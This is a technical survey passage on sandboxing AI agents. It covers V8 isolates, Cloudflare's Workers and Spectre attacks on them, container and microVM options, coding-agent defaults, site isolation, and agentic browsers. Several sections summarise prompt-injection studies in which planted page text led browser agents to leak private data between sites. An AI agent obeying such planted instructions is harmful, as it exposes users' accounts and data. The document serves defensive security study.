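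The record of the V8 sandbox suggests that data coming out of a sandbox needs particular attention. For example, a script in a sandbox might draw some charts and write a list of their file names, and the agent's scaffold, running outside, might open each file on the list to show it to the user. If one of the names is a link to the developer's access keys, the scaffold may open the keys instead. As with V8's list of property names, the mistake is that a trusted program acts on data from the sandbox without checking it. The scaffold should accept only ordinary files from the sandbox's own output folder.

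Text is harder to check. The script's output normally goes back to the model, and it may include sentences from a web page or a customer's email. Mohabi can look up an address in a table of valid objects, but there is no such table of sentences that are safe for a model to read. Whoever sets the agent's permissions therefore has to assume that the output may contain an injection, even if the script ran in a perfect sandbox.

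An agent's sandbox also has to limit what the agent can read, a restriction that both browser sandboxes leave out. Mohabi lets the engine read anything in its process because Firefox puts different websites in different processes, so the memory should contain no other site's secrets. A developer's laptop has no such separation, and an agent that could read everything but write only to its own folder could still collect every key on the machine.

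### Why a validator cannot judge purpose

No program can predict what every other program will do. Mohabi's validator avoids this problem by rejecting any code that is not in the required form. It rejects a write without a mask even if that write would always go to the right place. Once every write has a mask, a short proof shows that they all go to the right place, whatever addresses the program computes.

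Checking a script can show what it writes, but may not show whether the write is acceptable. Suppose an email from a supplier gives new bank details, and an accounts agent writes a script to update them. A checker could prove that the script changes only the account number in that supplier's record and makes no network connections. If a fraudster sent the email, the script would differ only in the digits of the account number. Even a perfect analysis of the script would miss the fraud, because the code doesn't show who owns the account.

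The company can add a rule for this case, such as allowing account numbers to change only after someone has telephoned the supplier. A program can enforce that rule if the call leaves a record that the agent cannot write. Many jobs have a few dangerous actions like this one that people can identify and write rules for beforehand, but that becomes impractical when the task is open-ended. A developer who asks an agent to fix a bug, for example, cannot list every acceptable change in advance.

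Browsers never solved this problem either. The V8 sandbox and Mohabi apply the same rule to every page because no page has a legitimate need to write to the browser's own memory. They don't restrict what a page does with its own site's data, so a webmail page can delete the user's drafts without breaking any sandbox rule. That is tolerable in a browser because the drafts already belong to that site and the user chose to keep them there. But an agent's user puts their own files inside the boundary so that the agent can change them, and those files are often what most needs protecting.

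## Running AI-written code in isolates, containers and virtual machines

Cloudflare uses V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, to run programs written by AI models. The company already used V8 to run its customers' code on servers around the world. In a Cloudflare talk published by AI Engineer, a conference series for developers, the speaker calls sandboxing untrusted code an old problem and gives browser tabs as the first example. A V8 bug that threatens Chrome's users may therefore also threaten Cloudflare's customers, because both rely on the same engine.

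### Code Mode and Dynamic Workers

An isolate is a separate instance of V8 with its own heap. One process can hold thousands of isolates, and a script in one should not be able to access objects in another. Cloudflare's Workers platform has used isolates since it launched.

In *Code Mode* (September 2025), Varda and Pai proposed running agents' code in isolates. Agents often reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to describe tools to a model and call them. Code Mode turns the tool descriptions into a programming interface in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with declared types, and gives the model a single tool that runs code. If a user asks what Alice said in a chat room, the model can write a short program that fetches the last thousand messages and returns only Alice's. Varda and Pai argue that models are better at writing such programs than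 at calling tools directly, because their training data includes millions of real programs but only contrived examples of tool calls.

Cloudflare runs each program in a new isolate, then discards the isolate. The program has no general internet access. It receives objects called bindings, each of which connects it to one permitted service. A supervisor outside the isolate holds the access keys.

Dynamic Workers, which Cloudflare opened to all paying Workers customers in March 2026, lets developers start such isolates from their own applications. *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster* (Varda, Pai and Gupta) reports that an isolate starts in a few milliseconds and uses a few megabytes of memory, while a typical container takes hundreds of milliseconds and hundreds of megabytes. By those figures, an isolate starts about 100 times as fast and uses a tenth to a hundredth of the memory. These are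 Cloudflare's own round figures, and the post gives no benchmark for them.

Sandboxes that start quickly can also be safer. If containers are slow to start, a developer may keep a few running and reuse them, leaving files or data from one task in place during the next. Isolates start fast enough that there is little reason to reuse them.

The main restriction is the language. Workers can run Python and WebAssembly, but short scripts load and run faster in JavaScript. Varda and colleagues consider this restriction minor because models write JavaScript well. Their argument is convincing for a program that filters chat messages, but a coding agent has to run a project's tests in whatever language the project uses.

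### Many customers in one process

Varda and colleagues acknowledge that security bugs are more common in V8 than in typical hypervisors, the programs that run virtual machines. The consequences can also be worse when isolates share a process, because an attacker who escapes from one may be able to read the memory of thousands of isolates belonging to other customers.

Chrome isolates code by using more processes. Cloudflare's *Security model* explains why the company does not give each customer a separate process. Every customer's code has to be available in every Cloudflare location, including small ones, so a single machine hosts thousands of customers and a processor core may switch between them thousands of times a second. Separate processes could easily make processor use ten times as high.

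Cloudflare instead limits what an attacker can reach from the shared process. It runs several copies of the whole system on each machine and assigns customers to copies by level of trust, so code from a free account never shares a process with an enterprise customer's. Once the process has loaded, Linux blocks all its access to files and the network, leaving it able to communicate only with other local processes. Container software can't usually be this strict because it has to read the customer's program from disk to start it. Cloudflare also installs V8's security fixes within a day.

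Developers who run isolates on their own servers don't get these protections automatically. Cloudflare's *Introducing workerd* (2022), which announced the open-source version of the Workers software, warns that workerd "is not a Secure Sandbox". Anyone using it for untrusted code has to add another layer of isolation, such as a virtual machine.

### A sandbox and a key for each isolate

*Safe in the sandbox* (Corry and Gupta, September 2025) describes two further barriers inside the shared process. One is the V8 sandbox, which confines corruption of the engine's heap to one region of memory. V8 originally put all the isolates in a process into a single sandbox, which limited their heaps to 4 GiB in total. Cloudflare needed far more, so it paid the software consultancy Igalia to make V8 support several sandboxes in one process. Each isolate now has its own sandbox, with 4 GiB of addresses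 for the heap and another 4 GiB for buffers and other data.

The other barrier is memory protection keys, which V8 already used to protect generated code. A modern Intel or AMD processor has up to 15 usable keys, and V8 needs a few of them, which leaves about 12. Cloudflare first gave each isolate's heap a random key. If a bug let one isolate's script read from another's heap, the processor would block the read unless the two keys matched. The chance of a match is about 1 in 12, so the processor would block about 92% of these reads. Cloudflare would then stop the script and investigate.

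Assigning the keys in a fixed order gives better protection against one common kind of attack. An attacker who has corrupted an array inside a sandbox may be able to use any 32-bit position in it, and each element can be up to 8 bytes long. The furthest such an access can reach is

2³² × 8 bytes = 2³⁵ bytes = 32 GiB.

V8 normally catches these accesses with 32 GiB of empty address space around the sandbox, but Cloudflare doesn't have room for that. A Linux program usually has 128 TiB of address space and each sandbox reserves 8 GiB, so at most 16,384 sandboxes fit. With a 32 GiB gap after each one, the limit would be 3,276.

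Cloudflare therefore packs the sandboxes side by side and rotates through the keys. With 12 keys, the thirteenth sandbox is the first to reuse a key, and the 11 sandboxes in between cover 88 GiB. An access that reaches at most 32 GiB always lands in a sandbox with a different key, so the processor blocks it.

For this guarantee, Corry and Gupta assume that the attacker can't run machine code of their choice, because such code could switch the keys off. Rotation also helps only against memory accesses that reach a limited range of addresses. A bug that let a script read any address could still expose the sandboxes that share the script's key, and a full process would have more than a thousand of them.

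### Spectre

Isolates in a shared process would need extra protection even if V8 had no bugs, because of a group of attacks called Spectre. To save time, processors predict which way a program will branch and start running the likely path. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but some of the data it read may stay in its cache, a small store of fast memory. An attacker's script can cause a wrong prediction that makes the processor read another customer's data, then work out the data from how long later memory accesses take. According to Cloudflare, V8's team says the engine can't defend against this.

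Cloudflare tried to stop scripts from measuring time. The clock in a Worker doesn't advance while the script is computing, and a Worker can't use several threads, because one of them could act as a timer. Browsers couldn't copy these restrictions without breaking existing websites.

Despite the existing defences in the Workers environment, Schwarzl, Borrello and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Process Isolation*, leaked 120 bits an hour there by getting the time from an outside server. They proposed monitoring the processor's performance counters for signs of an attack and moving suspicious scripts into their own processes. In a production test, the false-positive rate was 0.61%, and a false alarm did no harm beyond adding overhead to a legitimate script.

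Cloudflare adopted this defence, but Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service*, showed that the production version was not enough. They read a login token from a test Worker at up to 12 bits a second, 360 times the earlier rate. At that speed, a 256-bit key would leak in about 21 seconds instead of more than two hours. One weakness was that Cloudflare moved a suspicious script only after it had finished running, even though some Workers can run for many hours. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw.

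Schwarzl and colleagues describe the V8 sandbox, the protection keys and better detection as parts of Cloudflare's response. Corry and Gupta had written about the sandbox and the keys almost a year before the paper appeared, so Cloudflare presumably knew of the attack well before the public did. Schwarzl and colleagues conclude that hardware protection is the most effective defence for a shared process and that Cloudflare's software-only measures had failed. They also warn that the V8 sandbox blocks this attack but may not block other forms of Spectre.

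### WebAssembly, containers and virtual machines

One option for developers who need more than JavaScript is Pyodide, the standard Python interpreter compiled to WebAssembly so that it can run inside a JavaScript engine. Numerical libraries written in C can be compiled the same way, and a memory bug in one can then damage only the WebAssembly module's own memory. These libraries make Pyodide useful for analysing a spreadsheet, but it can't run ordinary Linux programs or libraries that nobody has adapted. Its safety also depends on the JavaScript around it, through which code could escape from Terrarium, Cohere's Pyodide sandbox.

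An operating-system sandbox runs a normal program on the user's computer but restricts which files and network connections the program can use. macOS has one called Seatbelt. On Linux, Bubblewrap can give a program a limited view of the file system and no network access. Both start almost instantly and let the agent use the compilers and libraries already on the machine.

A container gives a program its own file system, usually with all the software it needs. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Narasimha, 2026) points out that containers share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a single kernel flaw may let a program escape. gVisor reduces this risk by putting a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the host's kernel. The second kernel handles the container's system calls itself, which slows down programs that make many of them.

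A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on virtual hardware that the hypervisor provides. MicroVMs are stripped-down virtual machines that start quickly. Kata Containers uses lightweight virtual machines to run containers. Deno's main product is a JavaScript runtime built on V8, but for untrusted code it offers microVMs, which it says boot in under a second. An agent inside one has a full Linux system with package managers and background services.

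| Sandbox | Shared with the host | Main cost | Code it can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| V8 isolate | Process, JavaScript engine and kernel | A few milliseconds and megabytes | JavaScript and WebAssembly |
| Pyodide | The surrounding JavaScript engine and the kernel | Loading Python first; slower execution | Python and adapted libraries |
| Seatbelt or Bubblewrap | Kernel and any permitted files | Very little | Programs installed on the machine |
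| Container | Kernel | Hundreds of milliseconds and megabytes | Most Linux programs |
| gVisor | A small part of the kernel | As for a container, plus slower system calls | Most Linux programs |
| MicroVM | Hypervisor and hardware | Up to a second, plus memory for another kernel | Almost anything that runs on Linux |

The figures for isolates, containers and microVMs come from companies that sell sandboxes, and nobody measured them under the same conditions. With all six options, customers share a physical processor unless the operator gives each customer a separate machine. Spectre therefore remains a concern even for virtual machines, though makers of processors and operating systems put much of their effort into protecting the boundaries between processes and between virtual machines.

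### What coding agents use

Many coding agents don't use isolates, containers or virtual machines by default. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) examined the source code of eleven agents in July 2026.

| Arrangement | Agents |
|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox on Linux, macOS and Windows | Codex, Gemini CLI |
| Operating-system sandbox that the user has to turn on | Claude Code |
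| A choice of places to run commands, including containers | OpenHands, Mini-SWE-Agent, Hermes |
| No sandbox by default | Aider, Mistral Vibe, OpenCode, OpenClaw, Pi |

Codex and Gemini CLI both isolate commands with Bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. Gemini CLI can also use Docker containers or gVisor, and it removes environment variables that look like passwords or keys before it runs a command. Hermes can send commands to a container or a remote machine, but has no isolation of its own when it runs them locally.

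Rombaut found a similar spread among 13 agents, five of which rely on Docker. Most of those five were built mainly to solve benchmark problems automatically, which requires only a disposable copy of the project. The two studies disagree about Gemini CLI, which Rombaut lists as running commands in the local shell without isolation. Barbaste and colleagues had already found its sandbox in an April edition of their study, so the two studies probably counted optional features differently. In both studies, Aider and OpenCode have no sandbox.

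Project size doesn't explain the difference. Hermes has about 642,000 lines of code and OpenCode about 578,000, yet neither has an operating-system sandbox of its own. Barbaste and colleagues describe this as a choice about where to direct effort, since a sandbox for three operating systems takes thousands of lines of code. Hermes's developers concentrated on detecting planted instructions and dangerous commands. OpenCode parses each shell command to decide whether it needs permission, but allows most actions inside the project by default.

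Pi's developers left out a sandbox, arguing that a partial one inside the agent's own process "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". The history of vm2 supports this argument. However, the objection doesn't apply to Seatbelt and Bubblewrap, which enforce their rules through the kernel, outside the agent's process. Pi's users can add such a sandbox or a microVM as an extension, but without one the agent can do anything they can.

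Isolates have begun to appear in coding agents too. Codex can run tool calls as code in V8, and OpenCode has an experimental mode in which one tool runs scripts that call the other tools. This suits tool calling, but builds and tests still need a real operating system.

### Light isolates or hardware virtualisation

One argument for virtual machines is that they have a smaller attack surface. A hypervisor exposes a fairly small set of virtual devices to the code inside it, whereas V8 has to parse, interpret and compile any script it is given. Cloudflare concedes that V8's complexity gives attackers more opportunities, but argues that its bugs also receive an extraordinary amount of attention because Chrome depends on it.

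Cloudflare's other technical argument is that isolates give the provider more control. A virtual machine runs native code, which can read precise clocks and clear parts of the cache, and removing those abilities would break existing software. A provider that accepts only JavaScript and WebAssembly can withhold both abilities. The 2026 attack weakens this argument because the script got the time from another source. Virtual machines can also hide access keys from the code they run. Deno gives code in its microVMs placeholders, and a proxy outside replaces them with the real keys (Willison, 2026).

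Cost is the strongest argument for isolates. If 10,000 people each have an agent with an open sandbox, isolates of 5 MB would take 50 GB of memory, and containers of 200 MB would take 2 TB. Start-up time probably matters less, because a model may spend several seconds writing a program and a container may then take a few hundred milliseconds to start. Cloudflare plans to charge $0.002 for each one-off Dynamic Worker, plus processing time, and Varda and colleagues say this is typically negligible compared with the cost of generating the code. By the same reasoning, many businesses could afford something more expensive than an isolate.

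A provider can also combine isolates and virtual machines by giving each customer a virtual machine and starting a new isolate inside it for each script. An attacker who escapes from an isolate then reaches only the same customer's other scripts, and those scripts share the overhead of one virtual machine. This is the safer way to use isolates for a company without Cloudflare's engineers, because few other companies can install every V8 fix within a day, modify the engine to use protection keys, or sort thousands of customers by risk.

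On a developer's laptop, an operating-system sandbox is a sensible minimum because the agent can keep using the tools installed there. A virtual machine protects the kernel and the developer's other files better, but the developer usually has to share the project folder with it, so anything the agent writes in that folder is also on the laptop itself. Hermes skips its checks for dangerous commands when they run in a container, but for the same reason it restores the checks if the container has access to a folder on the host.

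## Site isolation and agents that work across websites

A virtual machine can keep a browser agent away from the files on a laptop, but the agent can still use every account that its browser is logged in to. Browsers protect those accounts from hostile websites with the same-origin policy, under which content from one web origin may not read content from another. An origin consists of the scheme, host name and port in a page's address, so example.com and www.example.com have different origins, as do the http and https versions of one page.

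Suppose a user has a recipe site open in one tab and a bank in another. The same-origin policy stops the recipe site's script from reading the account balance, even if the recipe page embeds the bank's page in an iframe. The policy doesn't restrict the user, who can copy the balance and paste it into a comment on the recipe site.

### Why the policy needed separate processes

Until 2018, the major browsers often loaded several sites into one renderer process and relied on code in that process to keep them apart. An attacker's page could bring a victim's site into its own process by opening it in an iframe or a pop-up window. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes two kinds of attacker who could then steal the victim's data.

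One kind of attacker exploits a bug to take control of the renderer process. This attacker can read everything in the process's memory and can also send false messages to the browser process, which has more privileges and manages cookies and saved passwords. For example, the attacker could use the compromised renderer to request the bank's cookies by falsely reporting that it is displaying the bank's site. Simpler bugs were also common. Reis and colleagues counted 94 reported in Chrome between 2014 and 2018 that let a page bypass the same-origin policy and read other sites' documents.

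The other attacker can only read memory. Researchers showed that the Spectre attack, which exploits processors' predictions and also threatens isolates that share a process, works from JavaScript on a web page. The balance could therefore leak even if the code that enforces the same-origin policy had no flaws.

Browser makers also tried to stop Spectre directly. Most made their clocks less precise, but this was probably never a complete defence because scripts can build their own timers or amplify the signal until a coarse clock is enough. Most also disabled a shared-memory feature that scripts could use as a timer, which disrupted applications such as AutoCAD. Compilers can add instructions that block dangerous predictions, but this slowed some workloads by up to 15%, and new variants of the attack kept appearing. Chrome's JavaScript team concluded that the compiler approach was impractical.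 Site isolation instead assumes that a script may read all the memory in its process, and keeps other sites' data out of that process.

### How site isolation works

Under site isolation, each renderer process may hold documents from only one site. A site is broader than an origin and consists of the scheme and the registered domain name, so mail.example.com and shop.example.com belong to the same site and may share a process. Chrome's engineers chose this coarser division because some pages change their origin while running to communicate with another part of the same site, which happened in up to 13.4% of page loads.

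When the user follows a link from the recipe site to the bank, the browser process replaces the recipe site's renderer with one for the bank. The browser process also keeps the tab's history, which may include partly filled-in forms, and gives each renderer only the entries for its own site.

Embedded frames took much more work. If the recipe page contains an advertisement from another site, it now runs in its own process. The recipe site's process keeps only a stand-in, called a proxy, which passes along the few kinds of message the web allows between sites. A separate process combines the pictures the renderers draw, so neither site can read what the other displays. Even the find-in-page command had to change, because it used to search all the frames in one process. The browser process now gathers results from several renderers without revealing one site's matches to another.

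Separate processes would achieve little if a page could download the bank's data into its own process. Web pages may load images and scripts from other sites, so an attacker's page could request the bank's account page as if it were an image. The browser would fail to display it, but its contents would already be in the attacker's process. Chrome therefore checks data before it reaches the renderer and withholds other sites' HTML, XML and JSON, which often carry private data, unless the server has agreed to share them.

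Servers often mislabel files, so Chrome examines the start of each response before deciding whether to block it. With this check, Chrome blocks fewer than 1% of responses, whereas trusting the labels alone would have blocked 20% and broken many websites. The filter lets through images, video and scripts from other sites because ordinary pages need them.

The browser process records which site each renderer may act for. It checks requests for cookies, passwords and permissions, such as camera access, against this record, without relying on anything the renderer reports about itself. An uncompromised renderer never requests another site's data, so the browser process can treat such a request as a sign of compromise and shut the renderer down.

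### Cost and rollout

Chrome's site isolation project took five years and added or changed about 450,000 lines of code. A page with four frames from four other sites now needs five renderer processes instead of one. Among Chrome users on Windows in October 2018, the median number of renderer processes rose from 4.4 to 6.2. Total memory use rose by only 9–13%, because each process did less work.

Chrome hides most of the delay from starting a process by starting it while waiting for the network and by keeping a spare process ready. Overall, site isolation increased the time until a page first showed any content by at most 2.25%. The increase was larger when users pressed the back or forward button, because those pages often load from a cache, with no network wait during which to start the process. For these page loads, the 25th percentile rose from 177 to 227 milliseconds.

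Google first separated web pages from browser extensions, then let companies isolate sites of their choice. With Chrome 67 in 2018, it turned on site isolation for every site on desktop computers. According to Chromium's overview, *Site Isolation*, that version defended against attackers who could read memory. Chrome 77 added protection against fully compromised renderers. On Android phones with at least 2 GB of memory, Chrome isolates only some sites, mainly those that users log in to, which uses 3–5% more memory.

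In the six months after the desktop launch, Chrome received two reports of bugs that bypassed the same-origin policy, compared with nine in the previous six months. Site isolation mitigated both. Attackers could still look for mistakes in the isolation itself. In PortSwigger's *Confining untrustworthy code*, Oskov listed bypasses that the team had fixed in features such as payment handlers and WebSockets.

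Mozilla announced plans for an equivalent in February 2019. Slashdot's *Firefox 'Site Isolation' Feature Enters User Testing, Expected Next Year* reported on a later stage of that work. Firefox now also runs different websites in separate processes.

### An agent's context joins the sites together

An agentic browser has a built-in AI agent, and the pages the agent reads accumulate in the model's input, or context. If the agent reads a bank's page and then a recipe site, the context holds text from both. Even if the two sites' renderer processes are perfectly separate, the agent can type the user's bank balance into the recipe site's comment box, as the user could.

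An instruction planted on a recipe site might make an agent leak data from another site by typing it into a page. The browser's defences cannot detect this leak, because they treat the agent's typing as the user's own. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a compromised agent with access to arbitrary sites as effectively a site isolation bypass.

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents leak private data from one website to another. The researchers built imitations of ten kinds of website that hold private data, including banks and pharmacies, and five kinds where an attacker might collect it, such as Reddit and Google Forms. In each test, an agent completed a normal task on a private site and then went to a page with a planted instruction. The researchers counted a leak only if the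 agent wrote exactly the data that the instruction requested.

All five agentic browsers leaked data. ChatGPT Atlas did so in 99 of 150 runs. With GPT-5.4 and hand-written instructions, the open-source browser BrowserOS leaked data at rates from 3% to 100%, depending on the two sites involved. It leaked most often on the imitation Google Forms pages, where the attacker controlled the whole page.

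Wang and colleagues also found leaks without an attacker. They embedded a private page in another site's page and asked BrowserOS to write a summary of everything into a text box. The agent copied private data from one site to the other every time. This setup almost guarantees a leak, so the 100% rate is weak evidence about ordinary browsing. When the agent visited the two sites one after the other with no planted instruction, the researchers saw no leaks.

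### Seven agentic browsers

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) of the University of Washington examined which data the agents in seven browsers could reach. They tested the agents by hand in January and February 2026, using small pages about an invented person called Alice. They wrote on an outer page that Alice liked cats, and in an embedded frame from another site that she liked horses. If the agent mentioned horses when asked which animals Alice liked, it had read the frame. When an agent refused or failed a request, the researchers tried at least three times in new chats.

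| Agent | Reads frames from other sites | Reads tabs from other sites | Types text when the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Only through chat memory | After permission |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
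| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |

An agent that can read another site's frame and type into a page can carry data between them. Atlas in Agent Mode also obeyed a simple instruction written on a test page. Roesner and Kohlbrenner combined these abilities to let a page steal the contents of a frame inside it, and then to let a frame steal the contents of the page around it. The second attack is the more realistic threat, because many sensitive sites refuse to appear in other sites' frames, but many pages contain third-party advertisements.

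Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet had the same abilities but refused the simple instruction. In at least one refusal, the model cited a rule against following instructions in web content, so that refusal came from its training. A more sophisticated instruction might succeed, so the same-origin policy in these browsers is only as strong as the model's resistance to prompt injection. Claude for Chrome worried the researchers most because it can run its own JavaScript in any page. It could also read passwords displayed as dots, as could Atlas in Agent Mode.

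Chat memory can carry information between sites long after the user has closed them. Near the end of the tests, Comet correctly listed seven animals from past conversations and pages. If one of those pages had been a fake bank site, the agent might later have given out the fake site's telephone number as the bank's. This could happen without a planted instruction if the agent did not keep track of where the number came from.

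Brave, Google and Microsoft responded to the findings. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a complete prompt injection attack. The paper recommends that users avoid agentic browsers for now, while the study's web page, which Roesner and Kohlbrenner updated in April 2026, only advises caution. These products change quickly (Chrome's agent gained the ability to type during the tests), so parts of the table may already be out of date.

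The security company Trail of Bits reached a similar conclusion in January 2026. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* describes attacks that made agents repeat false information, log the user in to an attacker's account and leak data from sites where the user was logged in. It traces these failures to missing boundaries between the chat, the company running the model, the user's websites and the wider internet. The agents' requests automatically carried the user's cookies, much as browser requests did in older attacks that forged a user's actions. Trail of Bits did not name the products, because their makers declined to coordinate disclosure.

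### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

Google designed Agent Origin Sets to give Chrome's agent boundaries like those between websites. For each task, Chrome keeps one list of read-only origins, where the agent may only read pages, and another of read-writable origins, where it may also click and type. If a user asks the agent to buy the ingredients for a recipe, the recipe site could be read-only and a supermarket read-writable, while the user's bank would be on neither list.

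Before the agent's planning model can use a new origin, a separate gating function checks whether the origin is relevant to the task. The gating function never receives the web pages, so text on a page cannot give it instructions directly. Chrome can also leave out frames from unlisted origins before it passes a page to the model, which would hide most advertisements. When the model writes a web address, a further check allows only known public addresses, because an address can contain stolen data.

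The lists resemble the browser process's record of which site each renderer may act for, since Chrome enforces them outside the model that reads the pages. The browser process can work out a page's site from its address, but deciding whether an origin is relevant to a task takes judgement. Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that it is unclear how Chrome decides this or how well that judgement resists manipulation. The lists also allow data to move from any readable origin to any writable one, so a bad instruction on the recipe page could still affect the supermarket order.

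Google's simpler first version tracked only the read-writable origins. This is consistent with the Washington study, which found several weeks later that Chrome's agent read frames from other sites. In August 2026, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) still described limiting agents to relevant origins as an extension of site isolation, but did not mention whether the separate read-only list was in use.

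### Filtering requests and separating components

An agent doesn't need most of the actions available on the sites it uses. For example, an agent that comments on software bugs has no reason to delete projects. Blocking particular clicks doesn't work well, because the same click can do different things on different pages, and an agent can often reach a forbidden page by another route. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) instead filters the requests that the browser sends to websites. To add an access key to an account, for instance, the browser has to send the site a request to add one, whichever pages or buttons the agent uses.

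For ceLLMate to recognise these requests, each website publishes a list of them with their meanings. The site or another trusted party writes the available permissions. Before the task starts, a language model selects the permissions the task needs, using only the user's request and the descriptions of the permissions. The user then confirms the selection. A permission can have conditions, such as allowing one purchase of up to $50. Without the limit on the number of purchases, an agent could buy two baskets at $49 each.

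Meng and colleagues tested the filter on GitLab, a site for software projects. They assumed that an attacker had taken complete control of the agent and wrote 12 attack scripts, including some that tried to delete projects and steal access tokens. The filter blocked all 12. It made a series of page loads take 7.25% longer when the site's list had 100 entries and 15% longer when it had 300, and it used about 25 MB of memory. A real agent spends much of its time waiting for the model, so users would probably not notice the delay.

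The filter cannot stop an agent from misusing a permitted action. An agent allowed to post comments could still post a secret in one, because ceLLMate does not examine what comments contain. The filter also needs websites to write and maintain the lists. Meng and colleagues compare this to writing documentation for programmers, which large sites already do, but small sites may have little reason to do this work.

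*IsolateGPT* (2024) separates the components of an agent instead. Rashidi compares its design to how phones isolate apps. Third-party components can interact only through defined interfaces that require permission, so a malicious travel app could not read the user's mail just because the same assistant used both. The isolation protected against compromised apps and data theft, and added less than 30% to the running time of most tested queries. This overhead is larger than ceLLMate's, but the two systems divide the agent at different places and their tests are not comparable.

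### What to carry over from site isolation

Site isolation separates processes by whose data is at risk, and this approach transfers well to agents. A browser starts a new process for a new site, and an agent could start a new context for each task, with only the logins that the task needs and no memory of earlier pages. Trail of Bits recommends going further and running the agent's web tools in a separate browser without the user's logins. The user can log in again where necessary, but loses some of the convenience that makes these agents attractive.

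The other part is to enforce the rules outside the component that may be compromised. A scaffold can record which sites' text has entered the context without relying on the model, as the browser process tracks a renderer's site without relying on the renderer. Trail of Bits proposes a strict rule based on such a record. An agent that has read nothing from the web may send requests anywhere. After reading content from one origin, it may contact only that origin. After reading content from two, it may send no requests, because nobody can tell which of them influenced it.

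That rule would stop many attacks, but it would also prevent an agent from comparing prices at two shops and ordering from the cheaper one. Wang and colleagues' defence, SOPGuard, is less strict. It labels data with the origins it came from and asks the user before the agent writes data from one origin into another. In their tests it stopped all the leaks and made the browser 2.07–5.79% slower.

Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, argue that restoring the same-origin policy is neither necessary nor sufficient. They built 28 linked test websites with 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which required moving data between origins. Site isolation could withhold other sites' data because web pages rarely need it, as shown by the 1% of responses that were blocked. Withholding that data from an agent would disrupt about two-fifths of its tasks on these test sites.

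The policy also does not protect against attacks that stay within one site. A shop's page contains the shop's own text, reviews by strangers and the customer's saved card details, all from one origin. A browser can safely display a hostile review as text, but the same review could lead an agent to place an order or post the customer's address as a public comment, without any data crossing between origins.

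Zverev and colleagues tested defences against a very strong attacker, who controlled the model's output whenever the model had read untrusted text. Between 53.2% and 73.2% of attacks succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' result, because many of these attacks stayed within one origin or made the agent take an unwanted action without leaking anything.

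SPIDES relies on website operators to mark which individual parts of a page they vouch for and which origins may receive each piece of private data. It then shows the main model placeholders instead of strangers' text and private data. To collect laptop specifications from several shops in an online notebook, for example, the model can put the placeholders into the note without reading the hidden text. It can also have a second model, which has no tools, process that text. If the main model needs to read a stranger's text, SPIDES requires the user's approval for later actions that could use the user's accounts.

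SPIDES blocked every attack and completed between 67.1% and 86.1% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the model. It prompted for an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. The design depends on website operators labelling their pages correctly. It also cannot always distinguish between recipients on the same site, so it could miss a private message sent to the wrong person.

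Sites can also cooperate by passing only small, fixed kinds of answer between them. If a user wants to know whether they can afford a laptop, one agent could read the bank's page and give the agent that visits the shop only a yes or no, not the balance. This limits how much can leak, but a false answer can still lead to a bad decision. Zverev and colleagues tested UCM, a system whose isolated model can return only restricted values, such as a number or an item from a list. Between 4.6% and 6.8% of attacks still succeeded.

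User approval remains a difficulty. Zverev and colleagues assumed an ideal user who recognises every unsafe request. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite research showing that people often miss or ignore warnings, and that frequent prompts make them less careful. Where possible, it would be better to ask the user before the agent reads anything, as ceLLMate does. The user can then choose which sites may exchange data before any of them can influence the request.

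## Fuzzing, AI bug-finding and the speed of fixes

Site isolation, the V8 sandbox and the sandboxes around coding agents have all contained flaws that let code bypass them. Browser makers look for such flaws mainly by fuzzing, which means running a program on very many generated inputs and watching for failures. In 2026 AI models also began finding large numbers of browser bugs, which is one reason browser makers now release fixes more often.

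### Why random text does not reach the compiler

A fuzzer for an image decoder can flip random bits in a photograph, and the decoder will often still process most of the file. A JavaScript engine, however, rejects a script with a syntax error before running any of it, so random text almost never gets past the parser. A script with correct syntax may still stop early, for example by trying to call a number as a function. The optimising compiler is even harder to reach, because the engine uses it only for functions that have run many times in a consistent way.

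Older fuzzers wrapped each statement in a try-catch block so that the script could continue after an error. Groß, Koch and colleagues (2023) explain in *FUZZILLI* that this hides compiler bugs, because the blocks add paths through the program and prevent a JIT compiler from applying many of its optimisations. When the researchers added try-catch blocks to scripts that had triggered real bugs, most stopped triggering them.

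In a 2018 bug in Safari's engine, the compiler checked once that an array held only decimal numbers, then wrongly assumed that creating a new object could not run any of the page's code. That code could change what the array held. To expose the bug, a script must run one function thousands of times with ordinary numbers, so that the engine compiles it, and then do something different. A fuzzer that generates scripts at random is very unlikely to produce that pattern.

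### How Fuzzilli builds its programs

Fuzzilli, a fuzzer that Google maintains, writes its test programs in an intermediate language and translates them into JavaScript only to run them. Each line performs one operation on existing variables or a constant, and most lines store the result in a new variable:

```
v0 <- LoadInt 42
v1 <- LoadInt 10
v2 <- BinaryOperation v0, +, v1
```

Fuzzilli can change this program in four ways:

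- It can swap an input, so that the third line adds v0 to itself.
- It can alter an operation, turning the plus into a multiplication or the 42 into another number.
- It can copy in part of another program, together with every earlier line that the part depends on.
- It can generate new lines, including some that run a function often enough for the engine to compile it.

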